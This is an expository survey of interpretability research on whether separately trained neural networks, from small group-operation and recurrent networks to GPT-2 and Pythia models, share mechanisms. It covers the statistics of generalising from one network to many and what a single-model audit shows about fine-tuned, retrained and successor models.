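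Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the 120 reorderings, changing only the seed. Most learned the odd-even representation and the standard one, but some learned others, and some learned more than two. The researchers also trained networks, including transformers, on six other groups, and found that these followed the general method but varied in which representations they used. They took this as evidence for "weak universality", in which runs share principles but carry them out with somewhat arbitrary parts, and against "strong universality", in which every run contains the same parts.

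The choice of parts is not entirely arbitrary. The networks learned the standard representation more often than another whose matrices are the same size, which puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a likely reason in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. The networks use a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange, with at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors. The smallest such set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so the more common circuit needs at least 25 neurons and the less common one at least 100.

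Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, went further by predicting, before training, which dimensions the embeddings would end up in. For the 120 reorderings, their theory left two equally small candidates, each using 16 of the 120 available dimensions. All 20 runs settled on the same one, and the researchers could not explain why. The median run had 90.5% of its embeddings (measured by squared size) in those 16 dimensions, but eight runs reached only 33% to 58% and still solved the task.

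Jeong and colleagues could also change the outcome with a small change to the initial embeddings. When they put 15% of the initial embeddings on the losing candidate, three of ten runs switched to it, and at 18% all ten did. In this case, the task left only a few possible end points, and the starting weights determined which one each run reached.

### Are the clock and the pizza one algorithm?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

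On a twelve-hour clock, the Chinese remainder theorem makes it possible to add two numbers by working separately with their remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For 10 + 3, the remainders after division by 3 are 1 and 0, which add up to 1. The remainders after division by 4 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5 and so leave 1. The numbers from 0 to 11 that leave 1 after division by 3 are 1, 4, 7 and 10, and those that leave 1 after division by 4 are 1, 5 and 9. Only 1 is in both lists, so the answer is 1.

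A clock with 59 hours cannot be split this way because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate sets. On one circle of Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, neighbouring numbers differ by 7, so a neuron that responds to one sum also responds to sums 7 or 14 away. On the network's two other main circles, neighbours differ by 20 and by 4, so each circle supports different wrong answers.

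Three circles together separate the correct answer clearly from its neighbours, although no single circle does. The clock's scoring formula gives the correct answer 1 point from each circle, or 3 in total. An answer that is off by 7 scores 0.99 on the first circle, −0.62 on the second and 0.19 on the third, for a total of 0.56. The highest-scoring wrong answers are off by 20 and score 1.94.

McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed grows only slowly with the size of the clock. By their formula, five randomly chosen circles are enough for a 59-hour clock, and 13 for a million-hour clock, if the correct answer must have a 90% probability of winning by at least a tenth of the number of circles. The trained networks showed the same slow growth. When the researchers replaced neurons with idealised wave-shaped responses, the networks stayed accurate in many settings, although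 the later layers of transformers needed a more complex wave than the first.

They count two algorithms as the same if they share a template, much as two programs can search a road network in the same order while storing their lists of places in different data structures. They treat the clock and the pizza as one algorithm because both combine approximate sets to single out the answer. At this level, whether a network multiplies or averages to calculate which sets the answer belongs to is an implementation detail.

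*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the two kinds of network are also nearly the same inside. The researchers trained hundreds of networks with one hidden layer and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. With or without learned attention, the neurons responded most when the two inputs were nearly equal on their circle, as averaging predicts. The researchers also downloaded the original clock and pizza networks and found that, in both, the signals entering the neurons formed the disc of midpoints that the pizza algorithm uses, not the ring that the clock algorithm would produce.

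In a network that kept the two embeddings separate, the signals instead formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this network in the same family, because flattening a torus in the right way gives the disc. This standard is generous, because any network with circular embeddings would meet it if its neurons receive only weighted sums of those embeddings. Its signals must then form a torus or some flattened version of it.

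A clock-like output doesn't prove that a network multiplies coordinates. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on a clock with 31 hours under several learning rules, and every run had a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, well within the clock range. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that torus networks also produce outputs that barely depend on the distance between the inputs. A good fit to the clock formula isn't enough evidence either, because that formula explains 81% of the variation in a pure pizza output.

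Both 2025 arguments come from the same group of researchers, and their evidence is mostly about modular addition. They extend it to reorderings using an explanation that, as Wu and colleagues showed, leaves much of the mechanism open. The evidence for one shared template is good for modular addition, but the case that the networks are identical in detail is weaker, since even the networks with and without learned attention had small but statistically significant differences.

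### How much do language models share?

Researchers can't yet work out the whole mechanism of a language model, so they compare parts. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They correlated the activity of every pair of neurons across models over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning they had counterparts in the other models that consistently responded to the same inputs.

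The universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation and fell into a small number of families. Some switch off attention heads, the separate units that make up a model's attention. Some make the model's prediction of the next token more or less certain, and others raise or lower the chances of a particular set of tokens.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through the training of five models. They appeared early and became more common, especially in the deeper layers. Over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Removing them significantly raised the model's prediction error, so the models rely on them.

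Two models can carry the same information in different combinations of neurons, which a comparison of single neurons misses, so the low share of universal neurons does not mean that the models differ in 95% of their mechanism. Coarser comparisons find much more agreement. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how attention heads respond to different kinds of tokens in models trained from four seeds. The large-scale layout of the maps was strikingly similar, although the researchers studied only one seed closely and could not explain the remaining differences.

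In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow larger and more capable. Similar representations can come from different mechanisms, as in the one-bit memories, so the circuits could still differ even if the hypothesis is true.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines whether separate runs acquire the same abilities at all, which is a different sense of convergence. It cites earlier work in which models of the same size tended either to solve a task reliably or to fail completely, depending on the seed, with a larger share succeeding at larger sizes. In its own experiments, on models in the same size range as van der Wal and colleagues', a capability appeared suddenly when a model learned the attention pattern the task needed. At these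 small sizes, one run may therefore have a mechanism that another lacks.

### When the tool varies

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. It also starts from random weights, so two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different dictionaries.

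*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) measured how many features match between autoencoders of the same size trained with different seeds. The share was 91.8% for dictionaries of 512 features, 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768. Almost half of the features in a large dictionary can therefore differ even when the model is the same.

Part of this variation comes from the choice of axes. Suppose some of a model's activity spreads over a plane. One autoencoder might describe it with features pointing at 0 and 90 degrees, and another with features at 45 and 135 degrees. Each feature is 45 degrees from its closest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.71, so the features don't match under a strict comparison even though both pairs describe the same plane.

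*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features that rarely reappeared across seeds lay in groups of dimensions that did reappear. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict the next token, while the unstable ones tended to respond to rare surface details of the text.

Comparing the features of two models requires a baseline from two autoencoders trained on the same model. If only 54.5% of features match in that baseline, a 50% match between two different models is nearly as high as the method allows. Without the baseline, the models would seem to share only half of their features.

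Methods that search for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, give more consistent results when they work with large components. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuit that handles the difference between living and non-living things, and repeated the search with three seeds and different sets of examples. Any two of the resulting circuits shared 80% to 100% of the connections found in either one.

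*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) ran a similar check on two protein language models, which process amino acid sequences instead of words. It used five seeds to search for the circuit that detects repeated sequences, and counted the components found with at least four of them.

| Component | Model ESM-3 | Model ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 149 of 180 (83%) | 102 of 124 (82%) |
| Neurons | 3,394 of 9,461 (36%) | 3,510 of 19,233 (18%) |

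The totals include every component that appeared in any of the five circuits. A list of attention heads from one search is therefore fairly reliable, but a list of neurons is mostly specific to that search. The researchers think the neuron lists differ partly because their method kept a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer, whether or not that many mattered.

### When one network has several explanations

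Even a perfectly stable tool would not settle every comparison, because more than one explanation can fit the same network. Suppose a network has to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Neuron P adds the inputs, and neuron Q is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. The output is P − 2Q, which is 1 − 0 = 1 with one input on and 2 − 2 = 0 with both on.

One analyst could explain this as counting the active inputs and subtracting 2 if both are on. Another could note that P − Q is 1 whenever at least one input is on, and explain the output as "at least one" minus "both". Both explanations give the same value for every neuron on every input and correctly predict the effect of removing either neuron, so no experiment on these neurons can decide between them.

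It can also be ambiguous which part of a network is responsible for its output. If we add an exact copy of each neuron and treat any output above 0.5 as 1, the network still works. One P and one Q are now enough for the right answer, so a search for the smallest sufficient circuit could return any of four pairs. If two runs produced this same network, two analysts could report different circuits and wrongly conclude that the runs had diverged.

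Researchers also proposed different algorithms for the networks trained on reorderings. Chughtai and colleagues explained them through matrix multiplication. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued for an algorithm based on neurons that respond identically to whole sets of reorderings, such as all those that move a certain object to a certain place. Wu and colleagues found that both observations were true of every network they examined, but that neither account was complete. The small sets of vectors that the matrices shuffle explain why a neuron has both properties.

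Wu and colleagues also showed why experiments had not settled the matter. Stander and colleagues had supported their account by changing parts of the network and checking the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network that could not work the way the account describes, and the results still seemed to support it. Passing such a test is therefore only weak evidence that an explanation is right, although failing would be strong evidence that the explanation is wrong.

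A network can also contain several mechanisms for what looks like one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this with 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models. One task was to work out who receives something in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The researchers searched for a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other variant in the pair. The circuits often failed this test. In the clearest cases, which included the sentence task in all three models, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. If separate training runs are compared using a different variant for each, this difference between variants could look like a difference between the runs.

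### Does an analysis carry over to another network?

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of neuron activations, that detects a property of the input, such as the language of a text. In a separately trained model, the neurons are in a different order and information is distributed differently among them, so the same weights would measure something else. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. *What, Where, and How* (2026) notes that the dictionaries of features they learn from two models have no built-in correspondence.

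An analyst can sometimes translate between two models by recording their activity on the same inputs and fitting a function that converts the second model's activity into the first's. A probe trained on the first model can then read the converted activity. This should work well for the recurrent networks that had to choose between two noisy signals, where a linear function of one network's activity predicted another's almost perfectly. It should work badly where one network never represents the property the probe detects. Even a successful translation shows only that both models hold the information, not that they compute it in the same way.

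A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights, so its neurons keep their order and a tool made for the parent works on it at first. How long the tool keeps working depends on how much fine-tuning changes the model. Over 80% of universal neurons in GPT-2 persisted between checkpoints, which is encouraging, but that result comes from ordinary training, not fine-tuning.

The behavioural evidence is mixed on how much fine-tuned models inherit from their parent model. When Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training, their models kept nearly the same weaknesses, but McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned versions of BERT relied on a shortcut to very different degrees. An explanation of one fine-tuned model may therefore not hold for another with the same parent.

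Relative findings may carry over between models better than exact ones. *What, Where, and How* compared the extent to which code models reuse their circuits from one language to another. The ranking was consistent across models, but the amount of sharing varied.

Wu and colleagues ran the most rigorous test of whether an explanation carries over from one network to another. They trained 100 networks, each from a different random start, on the reorderings of five objects. For each network, a program used their explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy without trying every input. If the explanation describes a network well, the guaranteed accuracy is close to the real one, and the calculation takes about a third as long as checking every input.

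Using Wu and colleagues' explanation, the program could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. It could not guarantee any accuracy for roughly half, although these networks solved the task just as well. Wu and colleagues found that many of them departed from the explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors, and others used a value that varied between neurons where the explanation requires a constant. The networks with the varying value also had larger weights and a higher error, so they had probably learned a worse solution. Using Stander and colleagues' explanation, the program could not guarantee any accuracy for any of the 100 networks.

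## What can be concluded from analysing one network?

Suppose an analyst had studied only one of Wu and colleagues' 100 networks and found that their explanation fitted it perfectly. The finding would be true of that network but weak evidence about the other 99, because the explanation gave no guarantee for roughly half of the 100. Analysing one network can prove that a mechanism is possible, but showing that it is typical requires more networks or a proof that the task allows no alternative.

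### What one network can prove

A single network that does a task without some feature disproves the claim that the feature is necessary. The food circuits of Phattanasri and colleagues learned with fixed connections, so such learning does not require synaptic plasticity. Fitzpatrick found nothing in his circle-catching agent that he could call a representation of shape in the conventional sense, and concluded that the task does not require one.

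Fitzpatrick mentions in a footnote that another agent he evolved did have a neuron that went high for diamonds and low for circles. So an agent can do this task without a shape neuron, but at least one agent evolved on it has one. He did not think such a neuron alone would amount to a representation, because something in the agent would also have to use it as one. But an analyst who had studied only the second agent could easily have formed the opposite impression of how these agents work.

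Such proofs hold only under the experiment's conditions. The food circuits had to keep a memory for a few dozen time units, so they do not show that an animal could keep a memory for years without changing its synapses.

A failed search proves less than a successful one. Phattanasri and colleagues' plastic networks with four and five neurons all failed, but the search may have missed a solution that exists. Fitzpatrick also tried to evolve agents for circles and diamonds of equal width. His best agent worked, though not robustly, and it is enough to show that the wiring can do the task, even if nobody finds out how.

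An analysis can also establish facts about the network itself, if the analyst intervenes. Beer traced the final catch of a circle to one interneuron silencing another at the right moment. He predicted that if he briefly cut the connection between the two, the agent would sweep past the circle and avoid it, and it did. This is good evidence about that agent, but not about the other six agents that scored above 90%, because their interneurons may divide the work differently.

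### How much do a few networks show about the rest?

If several runs turn out to share a mechanism, simple arithmetic limits how common the exceptions can be. Let p be the share of all runs that lack the mechanism. A randomly chosen run has it with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all have it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

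p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Randomly chosen runs, all with the same mechanism | Upper bound on the share of exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With one network, the bound rules out very little. Even if 19 out of 20 runs worked differently, an analyst who chose a run at random would still get the remaining one 5% of the time. For a larger number of networks, n, the bound is close to 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many networks.

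The bound is only an upper limit on p, the share of networks that lack the mechanism, and a single network can still shift a reasonable person's beliefs about p. If an analyst starts out thinking that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then after finding the mechanism in one network, there is a 95% probability that p is below 78%, which is still a very wide range.

Neuroscientists face the same problem with animals. In *What to do if N is two?*, Fries and Maris (2021) criticise the custom of pooling data from two or a few animals, or of repeating a test in a second animal. Many researchers believe that using more than one animal lets them draw conclusions about the population. Fries and Maris argue that a useful conclusion about the population would need more animals and a different statistical approach.

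One exception changes the estimate more than one confirmation. If one of ten runs uses a different mechanism, the upper bound on the share of such runs is 39%, compared with 26% if all ten match. The main result of *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), on transformers that process nested brackets, held up in further networks trained from other random starts. But one additional run reached comparable accuracy on long-distance matches with specialised attention in layer 0 instead of layer 1. The paper leaves open whether the solution is unique. The exception seems to show that it is not, since two different circuits solved the task, but how often each one appears is still unknown.

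The formula also assumes that the analyst can tell without error whether a network has the mechanism. Suppose a test always recognises the mechanism but also passes 20% of the networks that lack it. A random network then passes with probability 1 − 0.8p. Ten passes give an upper bound on p of 32% instead of 26%, and one pass gives no bound at all, because a network would pass 20% of the time even if no run had the mechanism. Such errors can happen. Wu and colleagues showed that standard tests supported an explanation of a network that could not work that way.

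Tools can also err in the other direction and make one network look like several. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues in which a common method for finding circuits gave substantially different results when they repeated it on the same data. Its own method repeats the search under 1,000 random deletions and keeps a component only if its chance of being included passes a threshold. Across 40 repetitions for each of 100 image classes, any two circuits for the same class shared on average 97% of the components found in either. This consistency doesn't show that the method found the right components, but an analyst needs it to compare two networks.

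### Why the best run is a poor sample

This arithmetic assumes randomly chosen runs, but researchers usually analyse the best one, which can be misleading. Suppose 80% of runs on a task find mechanism A, 20% find mechanism B, and networks with B always score slightly higher. If a researcher does 14 runs, as Beer did, the best run will have mechanism A only if all 14 do, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. The researcher will therefore report the rarer mechanism about 96% of the time. With 30 runs this rises to 99.9%, so doing more runs makes the problem worse if the researcher analyses only the best one.

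The best agent is the right one to study for learning how well a small network can do the task, and how it does so. What evolution usually produces is a different question.

Failed runs raise a similar problem. Researchers can reasonably study only networks that learned the task, but they have to decide what counts as success before looking inside. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) does this with eight language models that differ only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better), and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The paper separates the two groups by quality alone, fixed before any measurement of how easy the models are to interpret, and reports both. The stated reason is that broken models can look deceptively easy to interpret. Anyone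 who picked the most readable of the eight might therefore have picked a broken one.

Unexplained networks also make it harder to draw conclusions. Suppose an analyst examines 30 networks, explains 20 and finds the same mechanism in all 20. The 14% bound for n = 20 may be too low, since the other 10 networks may have been hard to analyse because they work differently. If so, a third of the sample consists of exceptions.

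### What counts as the same process?

A sample of runs supports conclusions only about the process that produced it, so the analyst has to specify that process. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* states that any statistical inference from a sample to a population requires a model of the population. For networks, the population depends on the architecture, size, range of starting weights, training examples, search method and stopping rule.

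Turner and colleagues also trained other architectures to reproduce a time interval. According to their main text, one type of solution occurred in none of the 400 ordinary networks, although a figure caption says it occurred rarely. It was the most common type in gated recurrent units (GRUs), whose neurons have extra controls over how much of their past they keep. If none of the 400 ordinary networks had it, the bound puts its share among ordinary networks below 0.75%. That would be correct for ordinary networks but would not apply to GRUs.

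The bound also does not cover solutions that exist but that training rarely reaches. When 40 ordinary networks all used the familiar cube of stable points for the flip-flop task, the upper bound on exceptions was about 7%. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* found other solutions by penalising the usual one. The two results are consistent because the penalty changed the training process. Studying the networks that training tends to produce is enough to predict the next run, but establishing what a task requires means considering all possible networks.

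### Why averaging does not help

If single networks are unrepresentative, averaging several of them may not help, because the average may not work at all, as with the averaged two-neuron rhythm. In one network, neuron 1 stores a bit with a self-weight of 6 and a bias of −3, while neuron 2 is idle, with a self-weight and bias of 0. In another network, the two neurons have swapped roles. In the average of the two, both neurons have a self-weight of 3 and a bias of −1.5. A single neuron needs a self-weight above 4 to have two attractors, so each of these has only one, at an output of 0.5. The averaged network therefore stores nothing, and less than 1% of any pulse's effect on the state remains after 20 time units.

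Renumbering the neurons before averaging would solve this case, but not every case. The inhibitory pair (weights −6, biases +3) and its mirror image (weights +6, biases −3) also store the same bit, but their average has weights and biases of 0 however the neurons are numbered. The analyst would first have to flip the sign of one neuron, which requires already knowing how the two networks correspond.

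Averaging the activity instead of the weights is misleading in a different way. After a pulse, neuron 1 has an output of 0.93 in the first of the two self-exciting networks and 0.5 in the second, and neuron 2 has the reverse. Both neurons average about 0.71 after a pulse and about 0.29 without one. Neither network has a memory spread evenly over two moderately responding neurons, as these averages suggest.

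Averaging can fail even when researchers know exactly which cell is which, as Golowasch and colleagues found with simulated neurons. It is safer to treat the networks separately and report counts, for example that neuron 1 stores the bit in one of two networks.

### How should researchers get from one network to many?

The walking circuits support Beer's view that researchers should learn to analyse one agent before they compare many. He and his colleagues could describe thirty circuits in the same terms only after they had worked out how to divide a circuit into dynamical modules. Without a method that works on one agent, researchers who study a larger sample only collect more data they can't interpret.

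The second step seldom follows, and it has not for the object tasks. Fitzpatrick's paper suggests a reason, citing what the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg called the law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention", which holds that it is far easier to build a system that behaves in some way than to work out how an existing one does it. Fitzpatrick notes that evolution gives up part of this advantage, because nobody designed the connection strengths. Each new agent therefore needs its own difficult analysis.

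Researchers could save work by using the first analysis to design a quick test for the other agents. For example, they could check whether each agent makes the mistaken catches that Beer's account predicts at particular widths. Only agents that did not make the same mistakes would need a full analysis of their own.

Turner and colleagues argue that anyone who uses trained networks as models of neural circuits has to chart the range of solutions that training produces. Their results suggest that this doesn't require enormous samples, because most of the 400 networks on each task fell into a few classes. If a mechanism occurs in a fifth of runs, a random sample of 14 networks has a 95% chance of including it. If it occurs in a tenth of runs, the same chance requires 29 networks.

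Comparing a collection of networks also shows which features deserve an explanation. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* used 20 runs to show that theta's separate population of neurons recurs, while the sharing among the faster rhythms varies. Analysing only one network would not have revealed this difference.

This approach loses detail. Turner and colleagues' graphs include only the states a network can reach through inputs like those in the task, and two networks with the same graph may still differ in how their neurons produce it. Also, nobody can train a large language model 59 times to get a bound of 5%.

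Another response is to look for a level of description at which runs agree. If one exists, an analysis of a single network at that level can carry over to the rest. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues imagined a best case in which researchers could catalogue a "periodic table of visual features" across models.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, breaks the hope into parts that researchers can test. He proposes five ways in which a component of one language model might correspond to a component of another:

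- **Function.** It does the same job.
- **Development.** It appears at a similar point in training.
- **Position.** It lies at a similar depth in the network.
- **Relations.** It works with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration.** It occupies a similar region in the space of weights or activity.

He then examined "1-back" attention heads, which attend mostly to the token just before the current one, in nine seeds of each of four sizes of the Pythia language models. In all four sizes, these heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the strongest head in every model explained 95% of the variation over training. The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest models, they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4. So researchers who had analysed one seed could have predicted roughly when these heads would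 appear in another, but not exactly which layer they would be in.

Some of this agreement is to be expected, because any two curves that start low and rise once at around the same time will correlate strongly, whatever else differs. Trott also measured what the heads attend to, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. More generally, a description shared by several networks is informative only if some network could have solved the task without fitting it. The minimal machine for the food task is too abstract to meet this condition, because every circuit that solves the task must reduce to it.

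Without examining many networks, the only way to reach a firm conclusion about all of them is to prove that the task requires a particular feature. For example, every CTRNN that produces a rhythm must have a loop through at least two neurons. Such proofs usually cover only the coarser levels of description.

The last option is to change the process so that the resulting networks differ less. Huang and colleagues offer their results partly as practical guidance for this. A developer could, for example, use a larger network or a penalty that simplifies the weights. Researchers who are free to choose the training method have little reason to pick one with scattered results, especially if they are developers who want to reuse an analysis, who have a strong reason to avoid it.

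However, an analyst who constrains training learns about constrained networks. Too much uniformity is a fault in models of animals, which differ from one another, and Huang and colleagues note that some researchers will want more variety. A smaller average distance between networks also does not rule out exceptions. If 5% of runs use a different mechanism, only 9.5% of pairs contain one network of each kind. These pairs barely affect the average, so the researcher still has to check individual runs.

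### What does an audit of one AI model support?

Psychologists distinguish research that describes one individual from research that seeks general laws, and Trott applies the distinction to language models. He argues that most interpretability research seeks general laws. An auditor who examines a model before its release usually wants to describe that one model. If a company serves the same weights to every user, what the auditor learns about those weights holds for every copy, and the sampling bound does not apply. The model's instructions and tools can still change its behaviour, so the audit has to cover them too.

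The bound starts to matter when someone applies the audit to a different model. How much of the audit's findings carries over depends on how the two models are related.

#### A fine-tuned descendant

A descendant starts with the audited model's weights, so it inherits the mechanism, which further training then modifies. In the one-bit memory, we can calculate how much the weights can change before the mechanism fails. If further training lowers the self-exciting neuron's self-weight from 6 to 5.5 and leaves its bias unchanged, the neuron keeps both attractors. At 5.4, it has only the lower one and can no longer store a pulse. An audit that reports such margins is therefore more informative about descendants than one that reports only that the memory works. Nobody can yet calculate these margins for a language model, but an auditor can estimate some of them by making small changes to the weights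 and repeating the tests.

A small change can also reverse behaviour while leaving most of the network unchanged, as with Setzler and Izquierdo's circle-catcher and its circle-avoiding descendant. An auditor who knew the first agent thoroughly would not know what the second would do, despite understanding almost everything else about it.

An audit of a parent model is therefore a good guide to where to look in the descendant, but auditors still have to test the descendant's behaviour. Earlier comparisons suggested that tools built for the parent may also work on the descendant, but auditors have to confirm this.

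A result from one fine-tuned network may not hold for others fine-tuned from the same base network either. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been comparing fine-tuning recipes using one run each. The team then repeated one recipe with the same data and number of steps, changing only the random starting values of the added weights and the order of the examples. The variance between these runs was roughly twice the variance from testing on a limited number of questions, which is the error people usually report. If two fine-tuned versions differ slightly on a safety test, the difference may come from the random seed rather than the recipe.

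#### A retrained copy

Retraining a model from scratch on the same data produces a separate run, even with the same code and seed, as Chang and colleagues' repeated runs showed. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites evidence that models can keep a fingerprint of their training seed. An auditor who has studied only one run also cannot know whether it was an outlier, like two of van der Wal and colleagues' 50 runs.

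Weaknesses carry over between separately trained networks more reliably than resistance to attack does. Chang and colleagues' most successful prompts worked almost as well on a separately trained model, so an auditor should try such prompts first on any retrained copy. But the best attack method usually differed between the two models, so a retrained copy may be vulnerable to a method that the audited model resists.

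#### A successor

A new generation of model usually differs in size, data and training method, so it comes from a different process. Audits of the old model, however many, cannot bound what the new one does, just as findings from 400 ordinary recurrent networks did not predict those from the GRUs. Trends across sizes can help a little. In Trott's study, larger models developed 1-back heads earlier and more strongly, and researchers can test whether this trend continues in a still larger model. But the largest model he used had 410 million parameters, and he points out that the models available to researchers are not a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and research groups built them for their own purposes.

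An audit of one network mostly helps researchers decide which weaknesses to test for in its successor, which components to look for and which interventions to try. Olah and colleagues noted that if mechanisms differ widely between networks, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stop changing every year.

Trott argues that even if automated tools let developers analyse each new model from scratch, researchers would still need a theory of how models resemble one another and where they differ. The tools also need checking on each new model, since a search that finds nothing may have missed something. An auditor can test for this by fine-tuning a known weakness into a copy of the new model and seeing whether the tool finds it.
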